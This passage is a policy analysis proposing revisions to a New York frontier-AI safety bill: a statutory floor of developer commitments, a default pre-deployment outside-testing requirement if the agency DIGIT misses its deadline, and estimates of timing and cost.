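Who benefits from an expiry date depends on what expires. A federal program that set security standards for plants holding dangerous chemicals was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Almost nobody had decided that the standards were a bad idea, but the Senate did not vote in time, and the government lost its power to inspect about 3,200 plants.

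New York should therefore be wary of putting an expiry date on the safety standards. An expiry date would be more useful for a detail likely to become outdated, such as the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The legislature could keep that threshold until 2030 and then require DIGIT to set a new one each year within limits in the statute. If DIGIT did nothing, the previous threshold would stay in force.

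A mandatory review is a milder option. The minimum-standards bill already requires one each year, and making DIGIT publish its reasons for leaving a standard unchanged would add little burden.

### Reworking section 1430

The minimum-standards bill would be considerably stronger with a statutory floor and a default for missed deadlines. The New York State Senate's text has neither. Here is how the floor might read:

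> Beginning July 1, 2028, each large frontier developer's framework shall commit the developer to: (a) set capability thresholds before testing a model against them; (b) give outside testers access to each new frontier model before deployment, including a version without safeguards; and (c) record which officer approved the deployment and why. Regulations may strengthen these commitments or substitute others at least as protective.

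And the default:

> If no regulations under this section are in effect thirty months after it becomes law, or at any later time, a large frontier developer may not deploy a new frontier model until outside testers have tested it for at least five hundred hours and the developer has published a summary of their findings.

The table assumes that the governor signs the bill on December 19, 2027, and that DIGIT gives developers 180 days to comply with its rule.

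| What happens | The bill as introduced | The reworked bill |
|---|---|---|
| DIGIT takes 19 months, as DFS already has on installment loans | Nothing binds developers until about January 2030 | The floor binds them from July 2028, and DIGIT's rule from about January 2030 |
| DIGIT never finishes | No standards, unless someone sues | The floor from July 2028, and the testing rule from June 2030 |
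| A court suspends DIGIT's rule in 2031 | No standards during the case | The floor and the testing rule |

The floor would bring some protection 18 months earlier and make a longer deadline for DIGIT less risky. Its main drawback is political, because legislators would have to agree on three technical commitments and lobbyists would have a specific text to attack. They might get "outside testers" changed to "testers", which would let a company use its own staff, and DIGIT would then have to restore the outside-testing requirement by regulation. The floor would also leave most of the hard work to DIGIT, because a developer could satisfy it with one day of outside testing and a threshold based on complete novices.

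The default applies when DIGIT has no rule "in effect", so a developer that persuaded a court to suspend a rule would have to meet the default instead. That would make suing less attractive. If the default applied only when DIGIT had failed to "adopt" a rule, a developer that won a suspension would have no standard to meet beyond the floor.

The default's direct cost looks manageable. If eight developers each release three models a year, 500 hours of testing per model comes to 12,000 hours a year, or about seven full-time testers. At $300 an hour, the whole industry would spend $3.6 million a year. A team of five would need two and a half weeks per model. It would probably be harder to find qualified testers whom developers will trust with an unreleased model than to pay them.

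This default is less certain to make DIGIT's rule arrive sooner. A developer that expected DIGIT to require 100 hours would want the rule finished, but one that expected 1,000 hours would be happy for it to be late. Congress avoided this problem in 1984 by choosing a default that almost any rule would improve on. New York's equivalent would be a ban on releasing new frontier models until DIGIT issued its rule. A ban would give developers a strong reason to want the rule finished, but it would punish them for an agency's failure, and legislators would come under heavy pressure to extend the date.

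The default would also need a penalty, because the violations the attorney general can currently sue over do not include releasing a model too early. The verifier bill fills the same gap by adding its own section to the list of violations. A reworked section 1430 could do the same in one line.
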